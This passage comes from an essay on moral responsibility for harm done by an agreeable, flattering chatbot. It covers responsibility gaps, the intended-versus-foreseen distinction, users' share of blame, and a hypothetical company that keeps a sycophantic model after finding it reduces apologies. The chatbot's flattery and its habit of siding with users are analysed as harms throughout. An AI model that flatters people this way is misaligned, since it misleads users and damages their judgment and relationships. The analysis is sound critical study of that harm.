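Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four related problems. An agreeable chatbot could produce all of them:

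| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise with an agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Each engineer made a reasonable change, and none could have foreseen the combined effect |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A counsellor uses the chatbot's advice and cannot tell a client what it was based on |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A council runs a family advice service on the chatbot, and the supplier will not disclose how it works |
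| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that her only job is to make the chatbot pleasant |

Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. If the law made companies pay for any harm their chatbots caused, victims would get compensation but not necessarily an explanation. Better tools for explaining a model's replies would not help if managers saw no reason to use them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system of people, rules and software to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. They call this "meaningful human control", but their paper only outlines how to achieve it.

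They also point out that culpability gaps existed before AI, in government departments and large companies. For unintended reinforcement, the gap in active responsibility may matter most, because a company can train a chatbot to flatter people for years if nobody thinks it is their job to check.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict. The vehicle's unpredictability does not excuse her for injuries to bystanders if she was negligent and made no effort to reduce the risks, or if she was reckless and sent it out knowing that the risk was high.

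A responsibility gap could therefore open only when everyone had taken due care. Königs does not rule this out, but challenges those who believe in such gaps to describe a case. They would have to identify conduct that is blameworthy when an ordinary machine causes the damage but blameless when an autonomous one does. Königs also doubts Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's fear that gaps would encourage carelessness, because careless people could still be blamed.

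Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that it makes no sense to accept that a responsibility gap exists and be untroubled by it, just as it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mainly an argument about what the words mean, and it does not provide the case Königs asks for.

The Cambridge chapter argues that people can be to blame for a harm even if they had no control when it happened. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist cannot steer at that moment, but can be blamed for choosing to drive despite knowing the risk. Ignorance is not always an excuse either. A driver who does not know that red means stop is still responsible, because drivers have a duty to know. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks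 and Veluwenkamp, 2023) denies that there is a gap even then. It argues that a harm is either blameless, which leaves no gap, or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

The sceptics are right that a maker cannot excuse itself merely by saying that its system learns, but their argument depends on knowing what due care requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this objection to philosophers who compare AI to bridges. A bridge's collapse may be nobody's fault if its builders took every reasonable precaution, and engineers broadly agree on what those precautions are. For learning systems, the precautions are themselves disputed and can change quickly. Since OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update in May 2025, for example, other chatbot makers have had little excuse for not testing for flattery.

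### Aiming at a harm and foreseeing it

A company can know that its product does harm without intending it. The rules of war show why this distinction might matter. Königs lists three widely accepted principles. Soldiers must never intentionally attack civilians. They may attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, but only if the deaths are proportionate to the military advantage. They must also use the least harmful means available. Under these principles, harm to civilians that is foreseen but unintended still needs a justification.

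A rough test of whether a company aimed at a harm is whether its plan would have failed without it. If a company trains a chatbot to please people and some of them become too stubborn to apologise to their friends, it was not aiming at their stubbornness, because it would have been just as successful if they had apologised. It would be aiming at harm if it wanted users to lose their friends so that they would spend more time with the chatbot. Even if the harm was not its aim, the company has to show that the pleasure it gave was worth the damage, and that less flattery could not have given nearly as much pleasure.

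In everyday speech, people do not distinguish "intended" from "foreseen" so sharply. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and affect the environment, and replies that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of readers said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped the environment, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally.

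A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had done so intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

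Knobe suggests that people may call harmful side effects intentional because they blame more readily than they praise. The ratings fit this explanation, but they cannot show whether people judged blame or intent first. According to *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, some explanations appeal to people's concept of intentional action and others do not. Knobe also cautions that the way people ordinarily use the word "intentional" does not settle whether a side effect really is intentional.

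The result suggests that the public may reject a company's claim that a harm it knew about was "unintentional", even if the company never aimed to cause it. Both of Knobe's characters knew what would happen and said they did not care, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people would judge a company that did not know about an effect, or one that regretted the effect and was trying to reduce it.

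### What users owe

Users often already have the tendency that an AI system reinforces. A man who complains to a chatbot about his sister was angry before he opened it. If it takes his side and he sends her a cruel message, he is responsible for the message, just as he would be if a friend had encouraged him. Technologies may shape what people do, but they do not determine it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Blaming the company more does not automatically mean blaming him less, because blame is not a fixed quantity.

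His responsibility to his sister is fairly modest. He should remember that the chatbot has only his side of the story, and talk to someone who knows them both before doing anything hard to undo.

The Cambridge chapter goes further and calls the user "the most obvious culprit" when an autonomous car or weapon does harm, because users should consider what might go wrong. This is reasonable for a commander who decides to deploy a weapon, but it suits chatbots less well because the maker knows far more than the user, who may also be the victim. Medsker and Virmani conclude almost the opposite about AI agents in the workplace. They place the most direct responsibility for harm on developers, and think the workers who operate the systems mainly need protection from blame.

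Cooper and colleagues warn that when users help to design a system, its makers may later shift the blame onto them. A company could say that users chose a flattering chatbot by giving its replies a thumbs-up. But each user was rating a single reply and probably did not realise that the rating might affect how the chatbot treated millions of other people.

A lack of knowledge or control can limit the user's blame as well as the maker's. People cannot correct for flattery they do not notice. A fair exchange leaves the choice with the user, but software that deceives people or exploits a bias partly bypasses their choice. A child, or an adult who is losing touch with reality, may have very little control left. Kaley was six when she started using YouTube, too young for anyone to fairly expect her to resist autoplay.

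The maker's share of responsibility depends on how much its system changed people's behaviour. Suppose 20 out of 100 angry people would send a cruel message without any advice, and 30 would send one after talking to a chatbot. All 30 are responsible for what they wrote. The maker shares responsibility for the ten extra messages, even though nobody can tell which ten they are.

### One maker at two dates

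Suppose a company releases an agreeable chatbot in March, after training it partly on thumbs-up ratings. It has checked that the chatbot is accurate and that people like it, but not whether it flatters them. In June its analysts compare randomly chosen users of the old and new versions. Among people who admitted to the chatbot that they had wronged someone, 50% of those with the old version apologised within a week, compared with 40% of those with the new one. If 10,000 such people use the new version each week, that is 1,000 fewer apologies a week. The company keeps the new version until September because users rate it more highly, which means about 13,000 fewer apologies over those three months.

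The main accounts of responsibility ask different questions about the company:

| Question | Release in March | Keeping the chatbot after June |
|---|---|---|
| Could it predict and control the replies? | No | Not individual replies, but it knew their overall effect and could withdraw the model |
| Did it take due care? | Only if a reasonable maker would not have tested for flattery | No |
| Could it have foreseen this kind of harm? | Yes, if other chatbots had already caused it | Yes, and it did |
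| Did it contribute to the harm? | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts are largely the same for the period after June. The company was reckless by Königs's standard because it knew of the danger and carried on. It is responsible under the Cambridge chapter's conditions because it caused the harm, knew about it and was free to choose otherwise. Matthias could still say that nobody controlled each reply, but this is a weak excuse because the company could have restored the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

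The problem of many hands also shrinks after June. Scattered decisions about data, ratings and tests produced the flattery, but a few managers, not the analysts, decided to keep the chatbot after reading the analysts' findings. Other gaps in responsibility may persist, since the managers may still be unable to explain to a particular user why the chatbot took her side.

The accounts disagree about March. Under Matthias's argument, no one would be to blame, except perhaps for failing to warn users. For Königs and the Cambridge chapter, blame would depend on what a careful maker would have known at the time. Failing to test for flattery looks negligent if the year was 2026, but the company might be blameless if no chatbot had ever caused such a problem. Under Floridi's faultless responsibility, the default answer is the same in both cases, because it depends on who contributed and not on what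 they knew.

This disagreement affects whether companies look for harm. If a company can be blamed only for harms it knows about, its safest course is never to run the June comparison. Treating a failure to look as negligence removes much of that incentive, but this rule may be hard to enforce because a company that has never looked has no incriminating report for anyone to find.

The company never aimed to prevent apologies, but after June it had to justify preventing them. A slightly higher user rating seems a poor justification when a less harmful version was available. Many people would probably say the company was now doing the harm intentionally, as many did of the chairman in Knobe's study.

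Users' share of the responsibility hardly changes in June, because they do not know what the company has learned. It would rise if the company published the figures and warned them, since someone who ignores a clear warning has less of an excuse. But a warning would not make users fully responsible, because warnings gave only partial protection in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.
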